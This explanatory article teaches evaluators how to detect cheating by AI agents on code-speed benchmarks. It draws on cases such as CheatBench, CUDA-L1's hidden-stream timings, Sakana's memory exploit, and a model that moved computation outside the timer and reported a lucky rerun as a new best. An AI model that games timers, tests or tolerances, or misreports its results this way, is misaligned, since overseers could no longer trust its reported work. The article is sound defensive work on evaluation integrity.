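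The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, has tested shorter reminders in *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine agents work in ten categories, including mathematics, drawing and software. In most categories, the prompt implies that the agent should do its own work, a planted clue leads to an answer or some other forbidden help, and the judge counts any attempt to use that help as cheating. In the software category, the agent fixes a bug as a "work-test for a job interview", and it cheats if it looks for the existing fix. The average cheating rate across the ten categories ranged from 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for Grok 4.7.

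Phan and colleagues then added a reminder to the prompts for four of the agents. It was either "Don't cheat!" or an instruction for the agent to solve the problem without help and hand in its own work. The table gives the average cheating score, rounded to the nearest per cent.

| Agent | Original prompt | With "Don't cheat!" | With the own-work reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 3 | 4 |
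| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 13 | 16 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37 | 17 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75 | 59 | 80 |

The reminders worked very well for Astra and hardly at all for Gemini. Most of these agents seem to respond better than o3 did in METR's tests, where asking it not to cheat made no difference, though the tasks were different. Small changes to the task description also matter. In a separate chess test, Phan and colleagues replaced a sentence about beating the best chess programs with one about playing "other players". Astra consulted a chess engine within its reach, which counted as cheating, in 90 per cent of games with the original wording and 15 per cent with the new one. Each wording was tested in 20 games.

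None of CheatBench's categories involves making code faster, so its cheating rates are a poor guide to how often an agent will cheat at optimisation. Some of its tasks also put an agent under more pressure to cheat than a fair speed test would, because they are impossible to pass honestly. In one, the agent counts jigsaw pieces, but the checker rejects the true count and accepts only a planted number.

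Since instructions don't stop every agent, evaluators should also enforce the rules technically where they can. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a setup that hides the version history, gives the agent a fresh copy with a single history entry, and blocks GitHub's addresses. Naman Jain of Cursor, which makes a code editor, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63 per cent of its successes on the same benchmark. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell only from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. Unless it found the answers another way, it could have solved most of the problems whose fixes it had looked up without doing so.

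Strict wording can also cause problems. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that models now follow instructions "almost to a fault" and that imprecise instructions can have unintended consequences. An agent that reads "do your own work" too literally might write its own sorting routine when the standard one is faster. The integer-sum contract therefore lists what the agent may do as well as what it may not.

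## Checking the measured time

The task contract defines which work the timer should cover, and the evaluator has to check whether it did. The work may have happened before the timer started, or may still have been running when it stopped. It's best to begin with a check that needs only arithmetic, then time the program again from outside, and leave the statistics until last, because averaging many runs makes the result more precise but doesn't correct a faulty timer.

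### Is the time physically possible?

A computer's memory can deliver only so many bytes per second, which sets a minimum time for any program that has to move a known amount of data:

$$T_{\min} = \frac{\text{bytes the program must move}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}$$

Nvidia's H100, a GPU used in data centres, can move at most about 3.35 terabytes per second to and from its main memory. A kernel that must move 2 gigabytes therefore needs at least about 0.6 milliseconds. A reported time of 0.1 milliseconds would require 20 terabytes per second, about six times the maximum, so the claim is false.

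For other kernels, the arithmetic takes longer than the data movement. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, stored in 16 bits each, on an H100 GPU. This takes about 137 billion operations, and the GPU can do at most about 990 trillion per second, so the arithmetic needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data needs only 0.029 milliseconds. Even if the GPU does both at once, the kernel can't take less than 0.138 milliseconds. The lab advises looking closely at any kernel that even gets near this limit, because real kernels seldom use the hardware perfectly.

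The same calculation gives the maximum speedup, which is the starting time divided by the minimum time. If the starting kernel takes 0.9 milliseconds and the minimum is 0.6, no kernel doing that work can be more than 1.5 times as fast. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT-5.5 kernel with a reported speedup of 374× on ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. If both versions had to read and write every number, the original must have been using less than 0.3 per cent of the memory's speed, which is hard to believe of such a simple operation in a widely used library. The timer may have been accurate, but the new kernel returned its input unchanged, and it passed because the test inputs contained no negative numbers.

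But the minimum depends on the method, and a better algorithm can lower it. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the Stanford lab's KernelBench. To multiply a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along one diagonal, by a full matrix, the starting code builds the whole diagonal matrix and does a complete matrix multiplication. The new code multiplies each row of the full matrix by one number and runs 64 times as fast.

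For 16-bit matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 on an H100, the complete multiplication needs at least 0.138 milliseconds, as before. The row-by-row method only has to read one matrix and write another, about 67 megabytes in total, which takes at least 0.02 milliseconds. An evaluator who used the first limit would reject a genuine result of 0.05 milliseconds as impossible. Before rejecting a time, the evaluator should work out the least data and arithmetic any correct method would need. If that is unclear, they have to read the code.

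The memory limit also applies only to data read from main memory. GPUs keep recently used data in a smaller, faster cache, so a kernel that runs repeatedly on the same small input can beat the limit without cheating. Using a larger input, or clearing the cache between runs, shows whether the cache explains the result.

### A second clock around the whole program

Many false times are physically possible, such as a report of five seconds for a program that takes ten, so the next check is to time the whole program from outside.

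Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case where this would help. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model had to speed up code that trains a language model, and the harness timed one call in that code. The model found a function that the program called outside the timed part, and moved all the relevant computation into it. The timed call then only had to look up the result. In outline, the change looked like this:

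```
Before                      After

prepare()                   prepare()    (now does the computation)
start clock                 start clock
do the computation          look up the result
stop clock                  stop clock
```

Anthropic had not seen this exploit in these tests before. It screens the record of every run for cheating and left the flagged runs out of the scores.

Suppose the timed computation takes 100 seconds and the rest of the program takes 5. After an exploit, the timed part might take 0.1 seconds, an apparent speedup of 1,000×, while the whole program still takes about 105 seconds. With a genuine 1,000× speedup, the whole program would take just over 5 seconds. A large saving in the timed part that doesn't shorten the whole run is therefore a sign of an exploit.

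The outer clock also counts fixed costs, such as starting the program and loading libraries, which can hide a small gain. The evaluator can remove them by running the program twice with different numbers of rounds, each round on a new input, and dividing the extra time by the number of extra rounds. If 10 rounds take 25 seconds and 110 rounds take 225, the extra 100 rounds took 200 seconds, or 2 seconds each. If the program's own timer gives 0.1 seconds per round, it is missing some of the work. This method also removes any one-time preparation, so the evaluator should report that separately. Whether it counts towards the score depends on the contract.

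A second clock also guards against changes to the first. The new code often runs in the same process as the timer and shares its memory and functions, so it may be able to replace the function that reads the clock, or turn off a step the timer relies on, as o3 did in METR's GPU task. The remedy is to run the timer in a separate process whose files and memory the new code can't change. That process sends an input, starts its clock, and stops it only when the complete answer comes back.

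Sending data between processes takes time too, so the two clocks will never match exactly. The evaluator should first measure the gap between them with the starting code. If the new code makes the gap much larger, someone needs to find out why, though the cause may be harmless, such as a library that takes longer to load.

### Waiting for the GPU to finish

GPU work is easy to mistime by accident. The main processor puts a job in a queue for the GPU and carries on without waiting. If the program stops the clock straight away, it has measured only how long it takes to submit the job. To measure the job itself, the program has to synchronise, that is, wait for the GPU to finish, before stopping the clock.

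A GPU can have several queues, which Nvidia calls streams. KernelBench recorded the start and end times in the main stream and only then waited for the whole GPU to finish, so its measurement left out work in any other stream. A kernel could put its work in a second stream and appear to finish almost at once.

This mistake led to one of the best-known corrections in the field. CUDA-L1 is a system that trains a language model to write faster GPU code, with the measured speedup as the reward. Its original abstract, still posted on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers, reports an average speedup of 17.7× on KernelBench's 250 tasks and a maximum of 449×. In the comments on that page, an outside programmer wrote that he and others had found severe timing errors, including missing synchronisation. He tested five randomly chosen tasks, fixing the timing and removing standard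 speed settings that the original code could also have used, and found speedups below 1.5×, or none.

The developers replied that they had fixed the synchronisation, and the paper now gives much lower figures. Li and colleagues explain that 82 of the 250 generated programs appeared faster than they were because they used extra streams, which produced an overall speedup of 18×. DeepReinforce, which built the system, calls the 18× speedups "entirely fake" in its *CUDA-L1* post. The *CUDA-L1* abstract for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, uses the corrected average.

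| Speedup | First results | Corrected results |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, all 250 tasks | 17.7× | 3.12× |
| Maximum, all 250 tasks | 449× | 120× |
| Mean, the 50 tasks with complete neural networks | 50.8× | 2.96× |
| Median, the same 50 tasks | 2.66× | 1.94× |

The corrected mean still uses KernelBench's default code as the baseline, so the drop did not come from a stricter baseline. On the 50 complete networks, the mean fell by a factor of 17 but the median fell by only about a quarter, because a minority of very large speedups had raised the mean. When the mean is far above the median, the evaluator should inspect the programs with the largest speedups first.

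One of the first results also shows why it helps to test changes separately. The system had combined three changes to speed up a three-dimensional convolution, a common operation in image processing, by 126×. The separate stream alone gave 124×, while the other two changes together gave no speedup. The developers took this as a discovery about how much time is lost when the processor and GPU wait for each other. A timer that ignored the separate stream would have produced the same pattern. The corrected results no longer include the 126× speedup, and the highest for any single-operation task is 65.8×.

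The developers' fix makes the main stream wait for the program's other streams before the harness records the end time. They found that instructions to the model weren't enough and that they had to change the measurement. The published fix waits only for streams on a list, so it depends on the list being complete. Waiting for the entire GPU before reading the clock is safer. The harness doesn't need to ban extra streams, which can legitimately save time by running independent jobs in parallel.

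Doubling the amount of work is a quick test for this fault. A large kernel should then take noticeably longer, and if it doesn't, the clock is probably measuring only the submission. The test doesn't work for very small kernels, because submitting the job can take longer than running it. If submission takes 10 microseconds and a new kernel takes 2 instead of 4, the total falls from 14 to 12, so the measured speedup is only 1.17× even though the kernel is twice as fast. The Stanford lab enlarged its shortest tasks for this reason, and aims for between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an H100. Its ReLU task went from 0.013 milliseconds to 6.97.

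### New inputs for every run

Harnesses usually run a program several times, and the program may reuse the answer from an earlier run. During CUDA-L1's training, some of its programs stored each result under the memory address of the input. When a new input arrived at the same address, the program returned the old result. The correctness check allowed small errors, and in a few cases the old result was close enough to the correct one to pass.

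The Stanford lab has seen an even simpler version, in which the kernel does nothing. The harness had already run the reference code, which left the right answer in memory. It then read the new kernel's "output" from the same place, which still held that answer.

If a program reuses stored results, its first run typically takes the normal time and later runs take almost none. Legitimate programs are often slower on their first run too, so this pattern doesn't prove that results are being reused. To tell the difference, the evaluator can change the numbers in the input but keep its size and memory address the same. A legitimate program will take about as long as it did on its previous run and return a new answer. One that relies on stored results will either slow down again or return the old answer.

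In regular use, the harness should create a new input for each run after the program's set-up, just before starting the clock. It should also fill the output memory with a meaningless value first, so that an answer left over from another program can't pass, and then check the outputs of the timed runs. The programmer who tested CUDA-L1 found kernels that passed the correctness test with results saved during warm-up, but whose real output afterwards was wrong.

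### Why the best time keeps falling

Even with a sound timer, two runs of the same code rarely take exactly the same time, because other programs use the machine at the same time and processors change speed as they heat up. Anyone who repeats the measurement often enough can beat the previous best time without improving the code.

Anthropic gives an example from its own use of Claude Mythos Preview, in which a user asked the model to make some code faster. At the end of the work, the model reran identical code in about 160 more experiments, most of which it gave names like "grind" and "finalgrind". It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds, 1.4 per cent lower, as "NEW BEST". In another note, it accurately described what it was doing: "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement".

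The fastest time falls because an extra run can lower it but can never raise it. Suppose the true average is 7.58 microseconds, and that individual runs vary around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. (Anthropic puts the 7.473 result about two standard deviations from the median, so this is close to the real case.) The average value of the fastest run then depends on how many runs there are:

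| Number of runs | Expected fastest time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.58 |
| 10 | 7.50 |
| 100 | 7.45 |
| 1,000 | 7.42 |

Under these assumptions, about one run in 44 will be at least two standard deviations faster than average. In 160 runs, the chance of getting at least one run that fast is about 97 per cent, so the model's "new best" was to be expected.

Interference from other programs can only slow code down, so the fastest run may be the closest to how the code would perform on a quiet machine. That makes a reasonable case for comparing fastest times, but only if both versions get the same number of runs under the same conditions. If the starting code gets one run and the new code gets 160, the new code will usually have the faster time even when the two are identical.

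If an agent tries 100 edits that don't affect speed and keeps the one with the fastest time, it has picked the luckiest of 100 runs, even if it never ran the same code twice. The evaluator should therefore time the final version again and ignore the timings the agent used to choose it.

The following rule is enough for most comparisons:

1. Choose the number of rounds before starting. Thirty is a reasonable minimum. In each round, run both versions on the same new input, in random order.
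2. For each round, divide the starting code's time by the new code's time. Report the median of the 30 ratios as the speedup.
3. Sort the ratios from lowest to highest. The 10th and the 21st mark the ends of an interval that will contain the true median about 95 per cent of the time, provided that the rounds are independent.
4. Compare the starting code with a copy of itself in the same way. Claim a gain only if the new code's interval lies entirely above 1 and above the interval for the copy.
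5. Keep all the rounds. If the result is unclear, start again with a larger number of rounds and report both sets.

An interval from 0.99 to 1.03, for example, is compatible with a small gain, no change or a slight slowdown, so the accurate report is that the test was too noisy to tell which occurred.

Li and colleagues used a much heavier procedure in training. They ran each candidate and the starting code in random order for 30 minutes on an otherwise idle GPU, which gave between tens of thousands and a million rounds. They divided the results into seven groups, discarded the measurement if the groups disagreed too much, and otherwise used the median of the seven averages. If a speedup was above 3× or more than twice the previous best, they measured it again on another GPU of the same type and accepted it only if the two results differed by less than 10 per cent.

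These precautions help against noise, but they don't correct a timer that stops too early. A kernel that hides its work from the timer by running it in a second stream will look just as fast on another GPU if the harness there measures time the same way.

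## Checking that the faster code still does the work

Accurate timing doesn't show that code returns the right answer, so the evaluator also has to check the output. Most harnesses run the old and new code on a few inputs and compare the results. Matching results are only weak evidence that the new code is right, though a mismatch usually means it is wrong.

Suppose a new version gives wrong answers on 1 per cent of inputs. Five random tests will miss the fault about 95 per cent of the time, and it takes about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. More tests won't help if they never include the kind of input that triggers the fault. Automated optimisation makes this worse, because the loop may try hundreds of edits and keeps the faulty ones that the tests miss.

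### What KernelBench checks

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025) gives language models 250 tasks. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as multiplying two matrices. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, which a good programmer might merge into one kernel, and level 3 has 50 complete neural networks. In each task, the model gets working PyTorch code and has to write a faster replacement. The harness runs both versions on five sets of random inputs, compares the outputs, and then times each version over 100 runs.

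Ouyang and colleagues tested whether five sets of random numbers were enough by running 100 generated kernels on 100 sets. The 50 kernels that passed all five also passed all 100, and the 19 that returned wrong values failed every time. This is good evidence that more random numbers of the same kind would add little. It doesn't show how the 50 kernels would do on another kind of input, such as much larger numbers.

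The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab has since listed the exploits it sees most often: library calls, unused kernels, answers left in memory and work that the timer misses. It says new exploits appear as it fixes the known ones, and are often harder to detect. It recommends reading any code that scores highly, even if it has passed every automatic check.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that translated PyTorch code into a working kernel, then combined and selected kernels over many rounds. Sakana claimed that the resulting kernels ran common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times as fast (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). Multiplying by a diagonal matrix ran about 57 times as fast. Whole neural networks mostly gained much less, such as 1.24× and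 1.4× for two that process images.

Sakana already knew its system could exploit the harness. It had thrown out some early results because kernels had reused answers from a previous PyTorch run. Outside programmers then tested the published kernels and reported a slowdown where Sakana had claimed a speedup. In a correction reproduced on Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* page, Sakana credited a reader posting as main_horse with helping to identify the problem. Sakana said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and that it could also exploit some of the tasks.

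METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) describes a similar problem with a kernel that ran far too fast. METR suspected that the kernel's output reused memory that the PyTorch code had just released, which still held the correct answer. METR removed the result.

Sakana apologised, tightened its harness and began revising the paper. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* (2025), a summary of a Nikkei Asia report, quotes Ha's estimate that the real gain would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", which presumably means a speedup of 1.1× to 2×.

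Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revised work, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in September 2025. They ran Sakana's new system on the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels and got an average speedup of 3.13×. When they left out the tasks they considered compromised, the average fell to 1.49×.

Not all of that drop came from cheating. Lange and colleagues excluded nearly 90 of the 200 tasks, most only because a language model had judged the PyTorch code needlessly slow. One of the two kernels they print as examples of cheating multiplies by a diagonal matrix row by row, and runs 51 times as fast as the original. CUDA-L1 used the same method, which gives the right answer for every ordinary input. The method is a legitimate optimisation of code that was slow to begin with, though it may not show much skill at writing kernels.

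Sakana's stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several sets of starting weights and several input settings. It covers both the forward pass, which produces a network's output, and the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the network's weights during training. On these tasks, Sakana's best forward-pass kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. The gains for the backward pass were smaller.

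### How an array of zeros can pass

An absolute tolerance sets a fixed limit on the error that a harness will accept:

$$|\text{new value} - \text{correct value}| \le 0.01$$

A check that accepts any output within 0.01 of the correct value works well if the correct values are around 1 or 100. If they are all smaller than 0.01, an array of zeros passes, because every zero is within 0.01 of the correct value.

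Softmax, an operation in many neural networks, turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. For a list of 200 equal numbers, each share is 0.005. A kernel that returns 200 zeros gets every value wrong, but it passes because each error is only 0.005, which is within the tolerance. The average share shrinks as the list gets longer. In KernelBench's softmax task, each row has 393,216 numbers, so the average is about 0.0000025, roughly four thousand times smaller than the tolerance. Enlarging a task to make it easier to time, as the Stanford lab did, can therefore make its answer harder to check.

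Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, tested whether an output of all zeros would pass the first 60 tasks in KernelBench's level 1. It passed four tasks with 16-bit numbers, for which KernelBench's tolerance is 0.01, and two with 32-bit numbers and a tolerance of 0.0001. Two invalid softmax kernels in the researchers' own results had already passed this way.

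One of these kernels applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of to whole rows. The values in each block added up to 1, so each row added up to 384. On average, the values were 384 times too large, but still only about 0.001 from the correct ones. The kernel scored 1.741×, and for two days the researchers treated it as their best result. The other kernel wrote only 0.3 per cent of its output and scored 283×. They investigated it only because such a speedup was physically impossible. KernelBench also has an automatic check for cheating, but it looks for library calls, and neither kernel made any.

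Agarwal and colleagues got these kernels from ordinary sampling, in which a model writes several answers with some randomness. They had not trained a model to get high scores or asked it to improve the kernels over many rounds. The kernels may have been mistakes that the check happened to accept, so they are weak evidence about whether a model was trying to cheat. Training a model with the same check as its reward would be riskier, because it would reinforce such mistakes.

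A better test compares the size of the error with the size of the correct answer. Agarwal and colleagues add up the squared errors, take the square root, and divide by the same quantity for the correct values:

$$E = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i (\text{new}_i - \text{correct}_i)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \text{correct}_i^2}}$$

An array of zeros gives E = 1, an error of 100 per cent, however small the correct values are. The paper requires E to be below 2 per cent, but a large array can meet that limit even if a few of its values are badly wrong. If a million correct values are all 1 and a kernel returns 0 for a hundred of them, E is only 1 per cent. The paper therefore also requires the largest single error to be below 5 per cent of the largest correct value, and this kernel would fail that test.

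Two further checks are whether the kernel fills as much of the output as the original and whether the result has the properties it must have, such as softmax rows that add up to 1. According to the paper, any one of its three checks would catch both bad kernels. The output-filling check seems unlikely to catch the kernel that worked in blocks, since that kernel appears to have filled the whole array, but its row sums immediately show that it is wrong.

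The evaluator can also remove or rescale the task. METR removed tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, because rounding could matter more than the answer. Rescaling the data keeps the task in use, but it is easy to forget to do this. Agarwal and colleagues wrote 12 tasks of their own and had to rescale one draft because its largest correct value was 0.0125, barely above the tolerance.

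### Planting faults to test the checker

Mutation testing measures how good a check is. Testers plant small faults in a correct program and count how many the check catches. In September 2026, Du, Luu and colleagues applied the method to KernelBench in *Measuring the Checker*.

Du and colleagues started with CUDA kernels that a language model had written for 188 tasks and that gave the same answers as the PyTorch code in their tests. They then applied about 120 rules, each of which changed one place in the code. A rule might turn a plus into a minus, start a loop one step late, or remove an instruction that makes parallel threads wait for each other. This produced 10,303 altered kernels. They removed those that didn't compile, duplicated another or behaved like the original, and kept 7,384 for which they had found an input on which the altered kernel failed and the correct kernel passed,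 so a fair test could catch every remaining fault.

KernelBench's five random inputs missed 1,248 of these faults, or 16.9 per cent. The rate varied a lot by type:

| Type of fault | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Plus instead of minus | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Rows and columns swapped | 14.4% |
| Meaning | Wrong choice when two values tie | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Last few elements skipped | 22.9% |
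| Synchronisation | Threads no longer wait for each other | 27.8% |
| Precision | Result stored in 16 bits | 78.6% |

The random inputs in this study lay between 0 and 1. ReLU changes only negative numbers, so removing it from the start of a kernel did not change the output. The array sizes also tended to divide evenly into the blocks that a GPU processes, in which case any code for leftover elements did not run. Testing with more random numbers from the same range would not have fixed either gap in the tests.

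The share of wrong AI-written kernels that pass KernelBench could be lower or higher than 16.9 per cent. Many wrong kernels fail on every input, as the 19 in Ouyang and colleagues' test did, which would lower the share. But a long search keeps whatever passes, which could raise it. The planted faults were also simple changes to fairly simple kernels, and Du and colleagues say that a high mutation-testing score can't prove a kernel correct.

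The method is better suited to comparing checks. KernelBench-Verified, a stricter version by Zhang and colleagues, caught 8.5 percentage points more of the faults than the original. Its four extra input settings accounted for 4.0 points and its tighter tolerance for 4.5. Each setting only multiplies the original numbers by a constant, so none can reveal a fault that depends on the size of the array. Du and colleagues chose the two inputs for each task that caught the most faults, and these caught 98.0 per cent. In a separate test, inputs chosen using half of the faults caught 94.8 per cent of the other half. Two well-chosen inputs therefore caught more faults than five random ones.

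Harsher test inputs can make correct code fail. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when computed from left to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting the large numbers first gives 1. A GPU often changes the order of a long sum, so very large positive and negative inputs can make two correct kernels give different results. Du and colleagues rebuilt a published testing method that used very large numbers, and their version rejected correct kernels 107 times.

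The test harness can also contain errors. Agarwal and colleagues briefly believed that three correct convolution kernels had errors of 140 per cent, because their checking code had given the old and new versions different random weights. They later tested the whole process with a hand-written kernel they knew was correct, which exposed four of the ten measurement mistakes they report. An evaluator can do the same before looking at any AI-written code, and should also test a few deliberately broken kernels, including one that returns only zeros.

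### When the correct answer never changes

Some tasks have the same correct output for every input. Task 13 in level 2 of the original KernelBench performs a three-dimensional convolution, averages the result over its channels, adds a number, and then applies softmax across the channels. After the averaging, only one channel is left. Softmax divides each value's exponential by the sum of the exponentials, so for a single value x it gives

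$$\frac{e^x}{e^x} = 1$$

whatever x is. The task then applies another function, tanh, and a scaling factor, so every output is tanh(1), about 0.76, times that factor. A kernel that Lange and colleagues print as an example of cheating uses this constant and runs 123.6 times as fast as the PyTorch code. A comment in the kernel explains the algebra. The code for the convolution is still there, but nothing uses its result, so the compiler can leave it out.

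If the task contract asks only for the same outputs on finite inputs, the kernel is a legitimate optimisation, and a company that really ran this calculation should want to skip the convolution. The finite-input condition matters because softmax of infinity is undefined, so the original would return an error value where the new kernel returns a normal number.

But the result can't support a claim that the system made a convolution 123.6 times as fast, because the new kernel doesn't need to compute one. If the purpose is to measure skill at writing kernels, the task is defective, and the evaluator should remove it from every system's score without having to accuse the model of anything. METR removed 45 of the 250 tasks for this and other flaws, including one type that took the average of a softmax, which is always 1 divided by the length of the list. The Stanford lab has since repaired tasks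 that applied softmax after an average, so their output now depends on the input.

Returning a constant is a benchmark exploit if the constant is close to the right answer on the test inputs but wrong for other inputs that the contract permits. For example, the average of a million random numbers between 0 and 1 is almost always within 0.001 of 0.5, so a kernel that returns 0.5 would pass with a tolerance of 0.01. It would be wrong if all the inputs were 0, because the correct answer would then be 0. To tell a legitimate constant from an exploit, the evaluator can ask for a proof that the constant is right for every permitted input. Such a proof exists for the softmax kernel.

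### Fewer bits per number

Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the amount of data, so a kernel that spends its time moving data can run about twice as fast. Rounding a typical number to the usual 16-bit format changes it by at most about 0.05 per cent, well within a tolerance of 1 per cent. Du and colleagues planted 183 faults in which a kernel stored its result in 16 bits, and KernelBench's check missed 169 of them. An evaluator who wants to forbid the change therefore has to look for it in the code.

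The errors can be much larger if a kernel also adds in 16 bits. If it starts from 0 and repeatedly adds 1, the total stops at 2,048, because the format can't represent 2,049 and rounds it back down. A kernel that averaged 10,000 ones this way would get about 0.2 instead of 1. Careful programmers often store numbers in 16 bits but add them in 32.

Whether lower precision is legitimate depends on the contract:

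- If the contract allows 16-bit numbers and the new code meets the accuracy target on realistic inputs, the gain is legitimate. METR notes that, in real use, people also judge kernels by how well the whole model performs, which makes a better target than a tolerance for each number.
- If the contract requires 32-bit arithmetic, the change is a breach, even if every output passes. The tolerance is there to allow for harmless rounding, and doesn't cancel a separate rule about the number format. Turing, which runs a benchmark for GPU kernels called KernelQuest, has a rule of this kind and does not accept speedups that come from reduced precision.
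- If the contract doesn't mention precision, the evaluator has no good grounds for calling the change cheating, but should not present the result as a like-for-like speedup either.

In the first and third cases, it helps to report how much of the gain came from the number format. Suppose the original kernel takes 4 milliseconds and the new 16-bit kernel takes 1.6, a speedup of 2.5×. If the original takes 2 milliseconds after someone converts it to 16 bits, the format accounts for 2× and the rest of the agent's work for 1.25×.

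### The order of checks

The cheapest checks should come first, and new code that fails one doesn't need the rest:

1. **Random and extreme inputs.** Run both versions on new random inputs, then on zeros, negative numbers, tied values, large numbers of the same sign, and an array size that doesn't divide evenly into blocks. Use only inputs that the contract permits, and confirm that a second correct program passes on each. If the correct output hardly changes from one input to another, repair the task before judging any code.
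2. **Relative error.** Compare the error with the size of the correct answer, over the whole output and at the worst single position. Where possible, calculate the correct answer in 64 bits, so that rounding in the original code doesn't count against the new code. Check any property that the answer must have. Du and colleagues found two KernelBench tasks whose own 32-bit code failed the benchmark's tolerance when they compared it with a 64-bit version. No 32-bit kernel can get a meaningful verdict on those tasks.
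3. **Cleared memory.** Run the new code in a separate process that has never held the correct answer, and fill the output memory with a meaningless value first. Then run it several times on the same input. Wafer, a start-up that tests AI-written GPU code, compares repeated outputs bit for bit. This caught a kernel that read beyond its allotted memory and used whatever it found there. A difference is a reason to look at the code but doesn't prove a fault, because some correct kernels add numbers in a different order each time.
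4. **A proof of equivalence, where possible.** As Ouyang and colleagues point out, no general method can decide whether any two programs always give the same result. Particular cases can be easy, though. The contract for the integer sum allows only a million values of n, so the evaluator can compare the formula with the loop on all of them, which settles the matter for that range. A function of a single 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible inputs. For larger problems, a mathematical proof can show that a new method is right in exact arithmetic, but the evaluator still needs to test the rounding and confirm that the code follows the method.

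## Testing whether the gain holds on other inputs

Code can give the right answer for every permitted input and still be faster only on the inputs in the test. The evaluator needs to repeat the timing on inputs the agent never saw. If the speedup is much smaller on those inputs, the evaluator then needs to find out whether the agent made the code fast for a range of inputs that matters or only for the test.

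### Specialisation and fitting the test

A specialised program and one overfitted to the benchmark are both fast on only some inputs, and their code can look almost identical. They differ in whether somebody declared the limited range of inputs, whether inputs in that range are common in real use, and whether the code stays correct outside it.

The table of three answers for the integer sum fails every criterion. An agent could fix the last failure by running the original loop for all other values of n. The function would then always be correct, but it would be faster only when n was 10, 1,000 or 50,000.

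Suppose a company's records show that nearly all its calls have an n of 1,000 or less. An agent that calculates those 1,000 sums during set-up and uses the loop for anything larger has made a useful specialisation, as long as it reports the limit. (The formula would be better still, but most functions don't have one.) Under the contract given earlier, the same code would show almost no gain, because only about one in a thousand random calls between 1 and 1,000,000 would use the stored sums.

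Similar questions come up with a kernel tuned for one matrix size:

```
if rows == 4096 and columns == 4096:
    run the tuned kernel
else:
    run the general kernel
```

Suppose the tuned kernel is twice as fast as the general one. The whole program runs 1.67 times as fast if 80 per cent of its running time goes on matrices of this size, but only 1.03 times as fast if the share is 5 per cent. The evaluator can't tell the share from the code and needs records of real use.

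The general kernel in the last line is the fallback. Without it, the tuned kernel might read past the end of a smaller matrix or leave part of a larger one unprocessed. If the contract permits only one size, the code doesn't need a fallback, but it should still stop with an error on any other size.

Some cases are hard to classify. The agents in GSO that sped up date formatting only for the default monthly format were optimising for the one test they had. But if most users keep the default and the other formats still work, the shortcut could be worth having, even though it isn't a general speedup of date formatting.

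### A fast loop that spoiled a benchmark

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) ran into this problem with its first set of benchmarks, released in 1989. The overall score was the geometric mean of ten programs' speeds relative to an old reference machine.

One of the programs, matrix300, did nothing but multiply matrices. According to *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, it spent 99 per cent of its time in a single line of code. A 300 by 300 matrix of 8-byte numbers takes up 720 kilobytes. The original loop kept fetching the same numbers from main memory because they had dropped out of the cache before the program needed them again. Cache blocking avoids this by dividing the matrices into small blocks and doing as much work as possible on each block while it is in the cache.

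Computer makers bought or developed software that applied the technique automatically. On one IBM workstation, an improved compiler made matrix300 more than nine times as fast but had essentially no effect on eight of the ten programs. With the new compiler, the workstation ran matrix300 about 730 times as fast as the reference machine, and the other programs about 30 to 140 times as fast. A ninefold gain on one program out of ten raises the geometric mean by about 25 per cent by itself. A customer who saw the higher score but didn't multiply matrices might have got no benefit.

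In *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released* (1992), Case called cache blocking a legitimate optimisation that was useful in many settings, and said the problem was that matrix300 had too much weight in the score. SPEC had included matrix300 to exercise the memory system, but cache blocking removed most of its memory traffic, so it no longer served that purpose. In *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks*, Dixit adds that some programs now finished so quickly that timing errors mattered more.

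SPEC dropped matrix300 from its next suites in January 1992 and moved the input data for every program into separate files. In matrix300, the data had been part of the source code, so an aggressive compiler could have done most of the calculation before the program ran. Under the new suites, one IBM workstation's floating-point score was 40 per cent lower than before, while a Sun workstation's was only 17 per cent lower. The suites also had many new programs, so the removal of matrix300 doesn't explain the whole difference.

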